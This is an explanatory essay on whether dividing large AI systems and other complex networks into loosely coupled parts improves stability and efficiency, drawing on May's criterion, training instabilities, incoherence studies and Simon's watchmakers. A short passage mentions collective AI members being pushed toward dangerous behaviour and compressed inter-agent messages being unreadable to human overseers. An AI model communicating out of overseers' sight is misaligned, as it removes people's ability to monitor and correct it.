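# Splitting a large intelligent system into loosely coupled parts: effects on stability and efficiency

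## The proposal and the terms it uses

In some large intelligent systems, every part acts on every other part, so a change anywhere soon reaches everything else. Others are divided into smaller parts that do most of their work alone and exchange a little information. Examples of the divided form are the two hemispheres of the human brain, the departments of a company, and the teams of AI agents that software developers now build. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. People who favour the divided form often do so for speed or convenience. A less familiar argument is that dense connections make a system unstable as it gets larger, and that dividing the system restores stability. A system is stable if a small disturbance dies away instead of growing.

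Some arithmetic explains the appeal. Among 100 parts that all act on one another there are 4,950 pairs, and each pair is a path along which a disturbance can travel. Sort the same parts into ten groups of ten, give each pair of groups a single link, and 495 paths remain. Fewer paths need not mean a more stable system, though, and the system may also do its job less well. The proposal contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

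1. Growth makes a densely connected system unstable.
2. Dividing the system into loosely coupled parts removes the instability.
3. The parts can still act as one intelligence.
4. The loss of efficiency is acceptable.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. If growth causes no instability, a developer may still divide a system to finish work sooner. If division removes the instability but the parts stop working together, the result is a hundred small, stable systems instead of one large one. If the divided system needs fifty times the computation, few people will build it, even if it is stable.

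The usual reasons for using several agents have little to do with growth and stability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical ones: parts of a task can run at the same time, a lone agent is a single point of failure, some agents can look for weaknesses in others' work, and debate may produce solutions that no single agent would reach. These reasons could all hold even if a single agent of any size were perfectly stable.

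In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a way to test the claim that the parts can still act as one intelligence. They count a group as a single agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what the group does. Their example is the actor-critic method, a standard design for programs that learn from reward. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward it will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score depends on how close that prediction is to the true reward. Neither part has the reward as its goal, yet the pair behaves like one agent that pursues it. The test has a loophole, because a goal that rates all outcomes equally fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes when something else in the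 system changes.

A group could pass this test without being very capable. *Superminds Test* (2026) measured ability on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. The agents together failed to outperform individual frontier models on complex reasoning, rarely combined information that different members held, and often failed trivial coordination tasks. Most posts received no reply. MoltBook is closer to a public forum than to an organised team, so the result is weak evidence about teams. It does count against the hope that having many agents is enough to make a group capable, and it suggests that the parts of a system can be too loosely coupled as well as too tightly coupled.

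### Three things called instability

Much of the confusion about the proposal comes from the word "unstable", which people use to describe a disturbance that grows, errors that accumulate over a long task, and parts that pursue conflicting goals.

Whether a disturbance grows depends on gain, the factor by which a part enlarges or shrinks a disturbance that passes through it. If a disturbance travels round a loop of parts and each trip multiplies it by 1.1, it is about 117 times its original size after 50 trips. If each trip multiplies it by 0.9, about half a percent of it is left after 50 trips. Only growth of this kind is instability in the strict sense, and the mathematics that connects instability to the size of a system applies only to such growth.

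Research communities may provide an example. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on work showing that tightly connected groups with uniform methods amplify their earliest signals and settle on an answer too soon. They cite the long dispute over peptic ulcers. Early studies favoured stomach acid as the cause, an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial hypothesis almost disappeared. A few dissenters kept it alive until decisive evidence for it arrived in the 1980s. Singer and Garzino Demo recommend diverse groups, especially in semi-independent clusters, which is close to the idea of loose coupling. But we can't use the ulcer dispute to separate the effect of sparse connections from the effect of different opinions, because loosely connected researchers who all believed in stomach acid would have made the same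 mistake.

Accumulating errors affect a system's reliability, which is the probability that it completes a task without an uncorrected error. An agent that makes such an error on one step in a hundred, independently at each step, will complete a 100-step task without one about 37 percent of the time and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. Later errors are no larger than earlier ones, but a longer task has more steps at which one can occur. Dividing the work might help, because one agent can check another, or it might hurt, because each handoff (the transfer of unfinished work from one agent to another through a message or summary) can lose information.

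Two parts with conflicting ends can each be stable and free of errors and still undo each other's work. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a pair of agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting as many as possible and the other as few as possible. Dividing a system can introduce a conflict that wasn't there before. Richard Ngo (2020) makes this point in *AGIs as collectives* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. The modules of one AGI learn together from a single objective, while the members of a collective learn separately and cooperate because it suits their individual incentives. Ngo expects that differing goals would often make the collective less goal-directed as a whole, although competition among the members could also push it towards dangerous behaviour.

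A developer who divides a system to stop disturbances from growing may therefore find that reliability has fallen, or that the parts now disagree.

### Coupling, modules and efficiency

Coupling is how strongly the state of one part affects the state of another. A proper description of a link also includes its bandwidth, which is how much information it can carry per unit of time, and its delay, which is how long a change in one part takes to reach the other.

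Two bakeries with one owner can illustrate the difference between coupling, bandwidth and delay. Every evening bakery A sends bakery B a note of its total sales, and for every ten extra loaves A sold, B bakes five more the next morning. If B adds only one loaf instead of five, the coupling is weaker, even though the notes are the same length and arrive at the same time. If A sends its complete till record instead, the bandwidth rises perhaps a thousandfold, but the coupling is unchanged because B still bakes five more loaves. If the note goes by post and takes three days, only the delay changes, and B responds on Friday to what customers wanted on Monday.

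Two parts that exchange few bits are not necessarily loosely coupled. A note with the single word "close" contains almost no information, but it stops B's production. A till record that nobody reads has no effect. This matters for AI agents because one short instruction can redirect hours of another agent's work.

A module is a group of elements that affect one another much more than they affect elements outside the group. A system is loosely coupled when the effects between its modules are weak, rare or slow compared with the effects within them. The definition is relative because the same one-second delay is very long between two computer chips but negligible between two firms.

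Efficiency is useful output per unit of total computation, regardless of elapsed time. If one agent finishes a job in eight hours and four similar agents finish it in three, the team is faster, but it uses twelve agent-hours instead of eight, so its efficiency is a third lower.

Claims about the efficiency of divided systems often rest on other measures. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a society of specialised modules that it says would use orders of magnitude less energy per task than using a frontier model for everything. Much of that saving presumably comes from giving easy tasks to small models, so it is weak evidence about a hard task that needs many modules at once. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of coordinated agents, claims that they have an exponential advantage in sample efficiency, a measure of how few examples a system needs to learn.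 But it concedes that there is no concrete theoretical proof that such systems are better overall than a single model.

### From tight to loose

Real systems differ in how much passes between their parts, how quickly it arrives, and whether the parts share an aim. The table lists systems roughly from tightly to loosely coupled.

| System | What passes between the parts | Delay | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
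| Layers of one neural network | Thousands of numbers for each fragment of text | Milliseconds or less | One training objective |
| Experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Numbers, by way of the layers they share | Milliseconds or less | One training objective |
| Hemispheres of a brain | Nerve signals, mostly through one large bundle of fibres | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | One body to keep alive |
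| Copies of a model exchanging text | Written messages | Seconds to minutes | Same training, perhaps different instructions |
| Firms in a market | Prices, orders and contracts | Hours to months | Separate |

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many alternative blocks, the experts, and a small component, the router, sends each fragment of text to only a few of them. The model is divided this way for efficiency. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the design has allowed models to reach trillion-parameter scale with manageable energy and computation. The experts are loosely coupled while the model runs, because they have little direct effect on one another, but they are tightly coupled during training, which adjusts all of them together with the router.

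Copies of a model could fall almost anywhere on the scale. Ngo observes that human language has much lower bandwidth than human thought, and that AI systems need not be designed with the same limit and could exchange data at an arbitrarily high rate. Identical copies can also share what they learn directly by averaging updates to their internal parameters, which Genewein and colleagues list among the advantages of digital intelligence. Firms are at the far end of the scale. They exchange little information but can still be strongly coupled, since one cancelled order may bankrupt a supplier.

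Donald Hobson, in a comment under Ngo's post, doubts that the line between one AI and several is a real boundary, and thinks many systems would be an ambiguous mixture. To make the idea clearer, he suggests, among other things, imagining that every cable between two sets of computers is cut. If both sides go on optimising for something, there were two AIs. By this test, two copies of a model would easily count as two AIs, but the top and bottom halves of one neural network would not. Surgeons have made a similar cut in some patients with epilepsy, severing the main connection between the brain's hemispheres.

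### One big brain or many small ones

Ngo's essay compares a collective AGI with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. He is interested in safety, but does not argue that the single system would be unstable. He thinks the single system would be more efficient because training shapes all its modules to fit one another. For the same reason, he says, a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. This comparison is only an untested intuition about brains.

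Another advantage of the collective, according to Ngo, is that its members can redesign the rules by which they cooperate, whereas modules that developed together are hard to rearrange. Hobson replies that human brains are hard to modify for many reasons that would not apply to an AI. Ngo also suggests that limiting the bandwidth between members would make their communication easier for people to interpret. Hobson agrees in part, because a narrow channel forces the members to send what matters most, but he adds that well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone who cannot decode them.

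The collective does worst at retraining. When many agents share a task, it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit for the result. An agent that starts learning a new skill may disrupt the others, and the resulting fall in reward teaches it to stop trying. Ngo ends undecided about which kind of system to prefer.

J. Storrs Hall raises the efficiency question most directly in the Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy*, where he asks whether two brains' worth of resources would be more effective as one big brain or two small ones. As evidence, he notes that evolution produced intelligence separately in octopuses, birds and primates, and at some point typically ended up with many smaller brains. He also argues that each way of thinking makes some discoveries easier and others harder, so no single mind could find everything that a population finds. He guesses that the most efficient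 arrangement would follow something like Zipf's law, with the number of minds inversely proportional to their size. Minds ten times as large would be a tenth as common, and each size would use about the same total resources.

Evolution worked under limits on food, birth and body size that a data centre does not have, and Hall accepts that new hardware may shift the best size. His guess is also compatible with Ngo's intuition, because a doubled brain may well be better at the hardest problems while most work in an economy does not require one.

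Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence: larger models, new algorithms, AI that improves AI, and groups of AGI agents. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. In the fourth route, many AGI agents would combine into a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, whose beliefs and aims might differ from those of any member. The group could overcome the limits of any one system, including how much text a model can read at once, by dividing a problem among specialists.

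They describe two ways to coordinate the group. One is a market, in which prices and auctions guide agents that follow local incentives, and the other is central direction. Human organisations need deep hierarchies partly because people can exchange so little information, whereas an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. This kind of central direction conflicts with the proposal to divide the system and communicate sparingly, because its advantage comes from exchanging more information. It may also couple the members more tightly, depending on how strongly they respond to what they hear.

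The report calls emergence in complex systems such as groups of interacting agents "poorly understood", and leaves open whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve more than its members could separately. It says that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Larger groups also need more orchestration, which could quickly bring diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues say it is currently unclear whether adding agents uses computation more or less efficiently than making a single model larger.

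## Why a larger system can become unstable

The claim that a densely connected system becomes unstable as it grows goes back to computer experiments at the University of Illinois in the 1960s. Gardner, guided by the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, generated random systems of two to ten elements and checked whether each system was stable (*Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, 1968). Each element would return to rest after a disturbance if left to itself. Gardner linked the elements with random strengths, some positive and some negative, and varied how many of the possible links were present.

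With no links missing, 75 percent of the two-element systems were stable, but only 55 percent of those with three elements, 33 percent of those with four and 25 percent of those with five. The samples were small, with 36 systems in the last group. Gardner had to leave out 37 percent of the links among three elements to get a 75 percent chance of stability, 58 percent among four and 83 percent among ten. The shift from unstable to stable also became more abrupt as systems grew. Systems of ten elements were almost always unstable when fewer than about 85 percent of their links were missing, and almost always stable when more were.

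Gardner attributed this instability to feedback. Suppose that A affects B and B affects C, with no effects in the other direction. However strong the links are, A settles because nothing disturbs it, then B settles because A has, and then C settles. A disturbance can return to A larger than it left only if C also affects A, forming a loop. More links create more loops, and a single loop that amplifies disturbances is enough to make the system unstable.

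Gardner and Ashby published their findings in *Nature* in 1970. Two years later Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, replaced the simulations with a formula that contradicted what many ecologists believed. As Thorne (2026) recounts in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, Robert MacArthur had observed in 1955 that food webs with more alternative routes for energy are more stable, which fitted a long-standing assumption that complexity protects an ecosystem.

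### May's criterion

May's formula describes a system by its interaction matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each element. The number in row 3, column 7 is the effect of element 7 on element 3 when the system is close to rest. Each number on the diagonal is an element's effect on itself. May set all of these to −d, where d is the self-damping, the rate at which an isolated element returns to rest.

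A system of two elements shows how such a table determines stability. Let d be 1, and let each element push the other in its own direction with strength a. If both start slightly and equally above their resting level, each falls back at rate 1 while the other pushes it up at rate a, so their shared displacement changes at rate a − 1. It shrinks if a is 0.5 but grows if a is 1.5, even though each element would be stable alone. If one element starts above its resting level and the other equally far below, the displacement changes at rate −1 − a, so it always shrinks.

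These two patterns of displacement keep their shape as they grow or shrink. Mathematicians call such a pattern an eigenvector and its rate an eigenvalue. A matrix for n elements has n eigenvalues. Some may be complex numbers, in which case the real part is the rate of growth and the imaginary part is the speed of an oscillation. Any small disturbance is a mixture of the patterns, and a single growing pattern eventually outgrows the rest, so the system is stable only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

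May filled the rest of the matrix at random. Each possible link exists with probability C, the connectance, and the link strengths have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The number of elements affects how strongly these links pass on a disturbance. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared displacements. If that size is 1, each element receives a push from every element linked to it, but the pushes have random signs and mostly cancel, so the expected square of the total push on one element is only σ²C. Adding the squares for all n elements gives nσ²C, so the size of the combined push is σ√(nC).

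The interactions thus multiply a typical disturbance by σ√(nC), while the damping removes it at rate d. The argument so far is only a rough one, but a theorem known as the circular law makes it precise, as Chen, Wang and Liu (2023) explain in *Stability of Ecological Systems*, a review of the theory. In a large random system, the eigenvalues that come from the links fill a disk of radius σ√(nC) around zero. Damping shifts the whole disk to the left by d. The system is stable if no part of the disk reaches past zero:

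σ√(nC) < d

When σ = 0.2, C = 0.2 and d = 1, a system of 100 elements is stable because the left side is 0.2 × √20, or 0.89. A system of 200 elements is unstable because the left side is 0.2 × √40, or 1.26. The limit is 125 elements, where 0.2 × √25 is exactly 1. Both systems have the same kind of elements and links, but after ten units of time the most persistent disturbance in the smaller system has shrunk to about a third of its original size, while the fastest-growing disturbance in the larger one has grown to about 14 times its original size.

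Squaring both sides of the criterion gives nC < (d/σ)². The product nC is roughly the number of elements that act directly on each element, and in this example it has to stay below 25. A system of a million elements can satisfy the criterion if only 20 others act on each element, while a system of 200 fails if that number is 40. The criterion therefore limits how many direct influences of a given strength each element can receive. Size matters when density is constant, because each added element then raises that number.

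The limit also depends on whether influences reinforce or oppose each other. Chen and colleagues list versions of the criterion for different kinds of ecological interaction, most of them due to Stefano Allesina and Si Tang. The table applies four of them to the same example, with σ = 0.2, C = 0.2 and d = 1. The formulas are for large systems, so the two smallest limits are rough.

| How linked elements affect each other | Condition for stability | Limit on the number of elements |
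|---|---|---|
| Each raises the other (mutualism) | σ(n − 1)C√(2/π) < d | about 32 |
| Some pairs raise each other, some lower each other | σ√(nC) < dπ/(π + 2) | about 47 |
| At random | σ√(nC) < d | 125 |
| One raises the other, which lowers it in return (predator and prey) | σ√(nC) < dπ/(π − 2) | about 947 |

In the first row, the left side grows with n rather than its square root, because pushes in the same direction do not cancel. A group whose members all encourage one another therefore becomes unstable at a much smaller size than one in which influence in one direction provokes resistance in the other. Research communities that amplify their earliest results, like the one Singer and Garzino Demo describe in the ulcer dispute, are closer to the first kind of group.

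### Chaos in random neural networks

In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers found a similar threshold in a model neural network where every neuron acts on every other with a random strength. The signal a neuron sends follows an S-shaped curve, which is steep when the neuron is near rest and levels off when it is strongly active. The slope of the steep part is the neuron's gain.

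The network's stability depends on the gain multiplied by the overall strength of the connections. If the product is below 1, any activity in the network dies away. If it is above 1 and the network is very large, the activity never settles down or repeats. Two copies of the network that start in almost the same state soon behave quite differently, which is the defining feature of chaos. But the activity doesn't grow forever, because the signals level off.

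*Glassy features and complex dynamics in ecological systems* (Altieri, 2022) describes a similar transition in a standard model of competing populations. When the interactions between species become more varied, the system loses its single equilibrium and the populations can fluctuate chaotically. Altieri also notes that researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain why living systems tend to be near the edge of stability. If they do, designing a system to stay as far as possible from that edge may have a drawback, because a network in which every signal dies away quickly can't keep information for long.

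The 1988 threshold for chaos does not depend on the number of neurons, because Sompolinsky and his co-authors made each connection weaker in larger networks. They scaled connection strength by one over the square root of the number of neurons, which kept the total input to each neuron about the same. A network of a thousand neurons and a network of a million therefore become chaotic at almost the same gain.

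### When size is not to blame

The weakest step in the inference from size to instability is the assumption, built into May's formula, that each link keeps its strength as the system grows. *Nonlinearity-generated Resilience in Large Complex Systems* (Fedeli, Fyodorov and Ipsen, 2020) uses the same model but divides each interaction by the square root of n. The n then cancels, and a large system is stable whenever σ is smaller than the damping. In the numerical example, growth from 100 to 200 elements would not reduce stability if σ fell from 0.2 to 0.14 at the same time.

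Fedeli and colleagues choose this scaling so that the equations behave well for very large n. Their choice is not evidence that real links weaken as a system grows, though some probably do. A manager with 200 subordinates cannot respond to each of them as strongly as a manager with ten, because both have the same hours in the day. If her attention to each person falls in proportion to 1/n, it falls faster than stability requires. Links between computers have no such limit, and a broadcast message can affect a thousand recipients as strongly as ten. Predicting whether a particular system will become unstable as it grows therefore requires finding out how the strength of its links changes.

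Real networks are also not random. Chen and colleagues object that assigning interactions at random, without modeling the underlying populations, leaves out much of the biology that determines whether an ecosystem is stable. But adding realistic structure does not always make a network more stable. In most of the cases they review, a network in which a few elements have very many links and most have few is less stable than one whose links are spread evenly. They also report that real food webs are stable only when most species strongly limit their own growth, which agrees with May's emphasis on damping.

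Thorne approaches the same question without random matrices, using a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. One looks for a quantity, similar to energy, that falls whenever the system is away from rest. If such a quantity exists, the system must return to rest. The simplest candidate is the sum of the squared displacements. Thorne shows that for this quantity, only the average of the two effects within a pair matters. If A pushes B up with strength 5 and B pushes A down with strength 5, the average is zero, and the link does not increase the sum. If the strengths are 5 and 4, the average is 0.5, and self-damping above 0.5 is enough to keep an isolated pair stable.

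For a whole network, these averages form a separate matrix. The system is stable if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is smaller than the weakest self-damping of any element. A less strict version gives each element its own weight, so that a strong effect on one element can balance a weak effect on another. A third version also gives a minimum speed of recovery, which is useful because one stable system can take far longer to recover than another.

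In his abstract, Thorne presents this as countering May's broad conclusion, but he later says, more accurately, that it does not negate May's results. The article contains no data or new simulations, and growth can still cause problems. If the averages are random, the largest eigenvalue of their matrix also grows roughly as the square root of n, so a large enough system fails the simplest test, although failing it doesn't prove that the system is unstable. Thorne does establish that strong links are harmless if they oppose each other closely enough. He proposes asking which structures keep a system stable as it grows, instead of whether growth makes it unstable.

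May's criterion also applies only to small disturbances, whereas a large one may reach a limit beyond which it cannot grow. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the sound system howls at a constant volume because the amplifier cannot get any louder. Such saturation prevents unlimited growth, as it does in the 1988 network, but it does not restore stability, and the howl still drowns out the person speaking.

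Fedeli and colleagues add random nonlinear effects to May's model to examine what happens away from the resting point. As long as the system satisfies May's criterion, a zone with no other resting states surrounds the resting point. A typical displacement that is small compared with this zone should therefore die away. The zone shrinks to nothing as the system approaches the threshold. Beyond the zone, the number of other resting states grows exponentially with n. A large system just inside May's limit may therefore recover from every small disturbance but not from a moderate one, so nonlinear effects can make the practical limit stricter than the formula suggests.

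Another simplification in May's model is that all elements respond at the same rate. Duthie (2018), in *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems*, generated a million random systems for each size from 2 to 50 and tested each system twice, once with equal response rates and once with rates that varied randomly around the same average. At every size above ten, more systems were stable when the rates varied. Among the largest systems, nearly all that were stable with varied rates were unstable with equal rates.

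The effect of unequal rates is small in absolute terms. Duthie used σ = 0.4 and linked every element to every other. May's criterion allows only six elements under those conditions, so stable systems were rare at most of the sizes he tested, with or without variation in the rates. He warns that giving a particular system unequal rates does not make it more likely to be stable. Variation also had no effect on systems in which all the elements reinforce one another. Duthie obtained much larger gains when he used a search algorithm to choose the rates, which raised the probability of finding a stable system by up to four orders of magnitude. A designer who can decide which parts react quickly and which slowly may therefore be able to stabilise a system without removing any links.

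### How developers keep large models stable

Large neural networks have the many connections that could produce May's problem, since each unit in a layer may receive signals from thousands of others. But while a language model computes a single output, signals run only forwards from layer to layer, like the influence from A to B to C in Gardner's example. A disturbance can still grow as it passes through the layers, but it cannot loop back. Loops do occur in training and generation. During training, the model's errors determine how its internal numbers change, and those changes affect its next errors. During generation, each word the model writes becomes part of the text it reads for the next one.

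Developers keep signals from growing between layers partly by choosing suitable starting values for the weights, the adjustable numbers that multiply the signals. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 signals of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight. By the same square-root rule that produced May's criterion, the typical size of the sum is 64 times the typical size of a weight. Developers therefore start with weights of about 1/64, which gives the layer a gain of about 1. If the weights were twice as large and nothing else limited the signals, the gain would be 2, and after 50 layers the signal would be about a million billion times its original size.

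Engineers make the links weaker in larger neural networks, using a method called scaled initialisation. It divides the strength of each link by the square root of the number of links, as Fedeli and colleagues do in their equations. Whether links in ecosystems also weaken as the system grows is an open question.

Training changes the weights, so good starting values are not enough. Modern models also contain normalisation steps, which rescale the signals to a standard size before they enter the next block of layers. If one block makes the signals ten times too large, the next block still receives signals of the usual size.

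Training can still go wrong. Developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and expect it to fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it suddenly jumps. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 such spikes during the training of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, almost all of them weights. The smaller versions of PaLM had none, which is one of the clearer signs that size can make AI systems unstable. After a spike, the team went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data.

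The instability did not continue as models grew further. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. In a smaller trial, its developers had seen some attention scores, the numbers that determine how strongly one fragment of text affects another, climb above 1,000. For K2 they added a rule that shrinks the weights responsible whenever a score passes 100. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion fragments of text without a loss spike, a sudden rise in the model's prediction error.

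K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, and it also differs from PaLM in its data and training method, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. K2 does show that a trillion parameters need not make training unstable. Moonshot AI kept its attention scores from growing too large by limiting them, without dividing the model into separate agents. The limit works like extra damping that acts only when the scores grow too large, and a fix of that kind may take much less work than a redesign.

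### The "hot mess" experiments

A model that trained smoothly may still behave erratically when people use it. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which is that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. If that is true, a very large model might have trouble acting as one agent even if its internal signals all stayed within bounds.

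His original evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked the same entities by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group judged it. These rankings are impressions, and they may reflect how much people know about each entity. Most of us, for example, have heard more about a famous scientist's mixed motives than about how an ant behaves.

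In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues test the idea on language models. They give a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is the scatter of the individual answers around that average. A clock that is always five minutes slow has only bias, while a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, but right on average, has only variance. With squared errors, the total is bias squared plus variance. They define incoherence as variance divided by this total, so 0 means that the model always makes the same mistake and 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction.

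Because incoherence is a ratio, it can rise while a model becomes more dependable. Suppose a model writes a program many times, and a fraction p of its attempts fail a certain test. The squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the incoherence is 1 − p. If the failure rate falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, the incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

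The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about how a model would act in situations that matter for safety. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. On all the tasks, incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models reason longer about hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate, so the arithmetic of p cannot explain the gap either.

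Long reasoning may not cause incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because it went wrong early on. When the experimenters instructed the models to reason more, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, incoherence should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger reasoning budget gives a model more opportunity to correct its mistakes.

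The results for model size are less consistent. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed the same or rose, and the rise was noisy. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did, and small and large Qwen3 models that reasoned for the same length were almost equally incoherent. These results weakly support the idea that intelligence brings incoherence, and the largest model tested is much smaller than Kimi K2.

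The trend is clearer in a simpler experiment, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They then let each network continue from its own previous step, so that any mistake affected everything after it. Incoherence rose with the number of steps and ended higher in the larger networks. But the larger networks also got closer to the target, because greater size reduced both bias and variance. Bias just fell much faster.

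A language model chooses each word partly at random, and each choice slightly disturbs what comes next. If later steps enlarge these disturbances, the scatter grows exponentially, as it does above May's threshold, and the system is unstable in his sense. If later steps only pass the disturbances on, the scatter grows slowly and is not instability of that kind. After 100 independent random steps of equal size, for example, the typical deviation is ten times that of a single step. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, but they did not investigate the mechanism, so their results fit either explanation. Both would make long tasks less reliable, as would the loss of accuracy in models when their contexts become very long.

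The experimenters had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the possible answers over groups of up to 32 responses. Variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, as theory predicts, and bias did not change. For a model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging four responses would cut the total error from 0.4 to 0.175. Averaging 32 would cut it to 0.11 but take 32 times the computation of a single response. No number of responses could bring the error below 0.1, because averaging does not reduce bias.

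The averaged answers come from copies of one model that do not communicate until someone combines their results, which is an extreme form of loose coupling. Averaging removes the mistakes that differ between the copies but leaves the ones they share. It is hard to apply to an agent that acts in the world, as Hägele and colleagues point out, because the agent usually can't undo an action and try again. Several copies could each propose an action before any of them acts, but they would have to agree on the current state of the task before every step.

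## How splitting changes stability

May's criterion describes a system that already exists. Two decades earlier, *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) had asked how a system with many parts could reach a stable arrangement, and its answer was an early argument for division. Ashby starts from the puzzle that learning usually improves an animal's behaviour, although no nerve cell can tell what an improvement is. An engine driver's neurons close the throttle at a red light, but none of them understands trains or accidents. Ashby's solution is a kind of natural selection inside the brain, in which arrangements that produce unstable behaviour break down and tend to be replaced by stable ones, which last.

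The length of such a search depends on whether parts can keep their successes. Suppose 1,000 parts each have an even chance of finding a suitable setting at each trial. If all must succeed in the same trial, the system needs about 2 to the power 1,000 trials, a number with 302 digits. If the parts take turns and each keeps its setting once it succeeds, they need two trials each on average, or 2,000 in total. If they all try at once and only the failures try again, about half of the remaining parts succeed in each round, and eleven rounds are usually enough.

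Ashby concluded that a system can accumulate adaptations only if its parts are not fully joined, and he thought physiologists were wrong to assume that more cross-connections always help. He later recorded a better proof that the parts that learn have to be separate in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956).

The parts have to be very well separated. Suppose all the parts try at once, but in every round changes elsewhere upset 1 percent of the parts that have succeeded. In the long run about 98 percent of the parts are right, yet all 1,000 are right in only about one round in 400 million. If the changes upset only 0.1 percent, all 1,000 are right in about one round in seven. A system of 100 parts does equally well at 1 percent, so a system with ten times as many parts can tolerate only a tenth the rate of disruption.

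Ashby's argument also depends on the parts being able to succeed separately, because dividing a system speeds up the search only if the task can be divided too. Some of his own examples show that the parts often can't succeed separately. When an animal chews, a tongue movement that is right while the teeth are parting is wrong while they are closing. Whether a tongue movement is correct always depends on the jaw, so the tongue cannot find its correct setting before the jaw does.

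### The watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon made a similar argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using a parable about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds small assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the assembly in his hands.

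If each added part carries a 1 percent chance of interruption, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora completes nine out of ten assemblies. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he loses about five parts' work at each interruption, against about 100 for Tempus. From these ratios, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. This estimate undercounts the work in the assemblies that Hora finishes without interruption. With all the work counted, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000.

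Even in the parable, dividing the work adds steps, because the assemblies have to be joined. If the telephone never rang, Hora would need 1,110 steps and Tempus only 1,000. Tempus is faster as long as the telephone interrupts fewer than about one step in 5,000.

Simon doesn't take the number seriously, but uses it to argue that complex forms evolve much sooner if there are stable intermediate forms. A finished watch by Tempus is no less stable than one by Hora. The parable, like Ashby's argument, is about how quickly a working system can form, so neither proves that a divided system is more stable once it is running.

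Simon's idea of near-decomposability is closer to that question. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of his paper, explains that the parts of a nearly decomposable system behave almost independently in the short run because they are loosely coupled. Heat in a building is an example. Suppose a thick wall separates two flats, and the doors inside each flat are open. Half of any temperature difference between two rooms in the same flat disappears every ten minutes, while half of the difference between the flats disappears every 20 hours. After an hour, the rooms within each flat differ by only a sixty-fourth of their original difference, but the flats still differ by 97 percent of theirs.

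Someone predicting a room's temperature over the next hour can ignore the flat next door. To predict it over the next week, they need that flat's average temperature, but not the temperature of each room. Only the slow changes pass between modules. This makes the system easier to understand and may reduce how much information the modules have to exchange. It doesn't guarantee stability, since a disturbance that passes slowly between modules can still grow.

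### Cutting a system in half

May's criterion can be used to calculate how a cut affects stability. The unstable 200-element system (σ = 0.2, C = 0.2, d = 1) had a disk of eigenvalues with a radius of 1.26, above the limit of 1. Cutting it into two unlinked halves of 100 elements reduces the radius for each half to 0.89, so each is stable, like the 100-element system.

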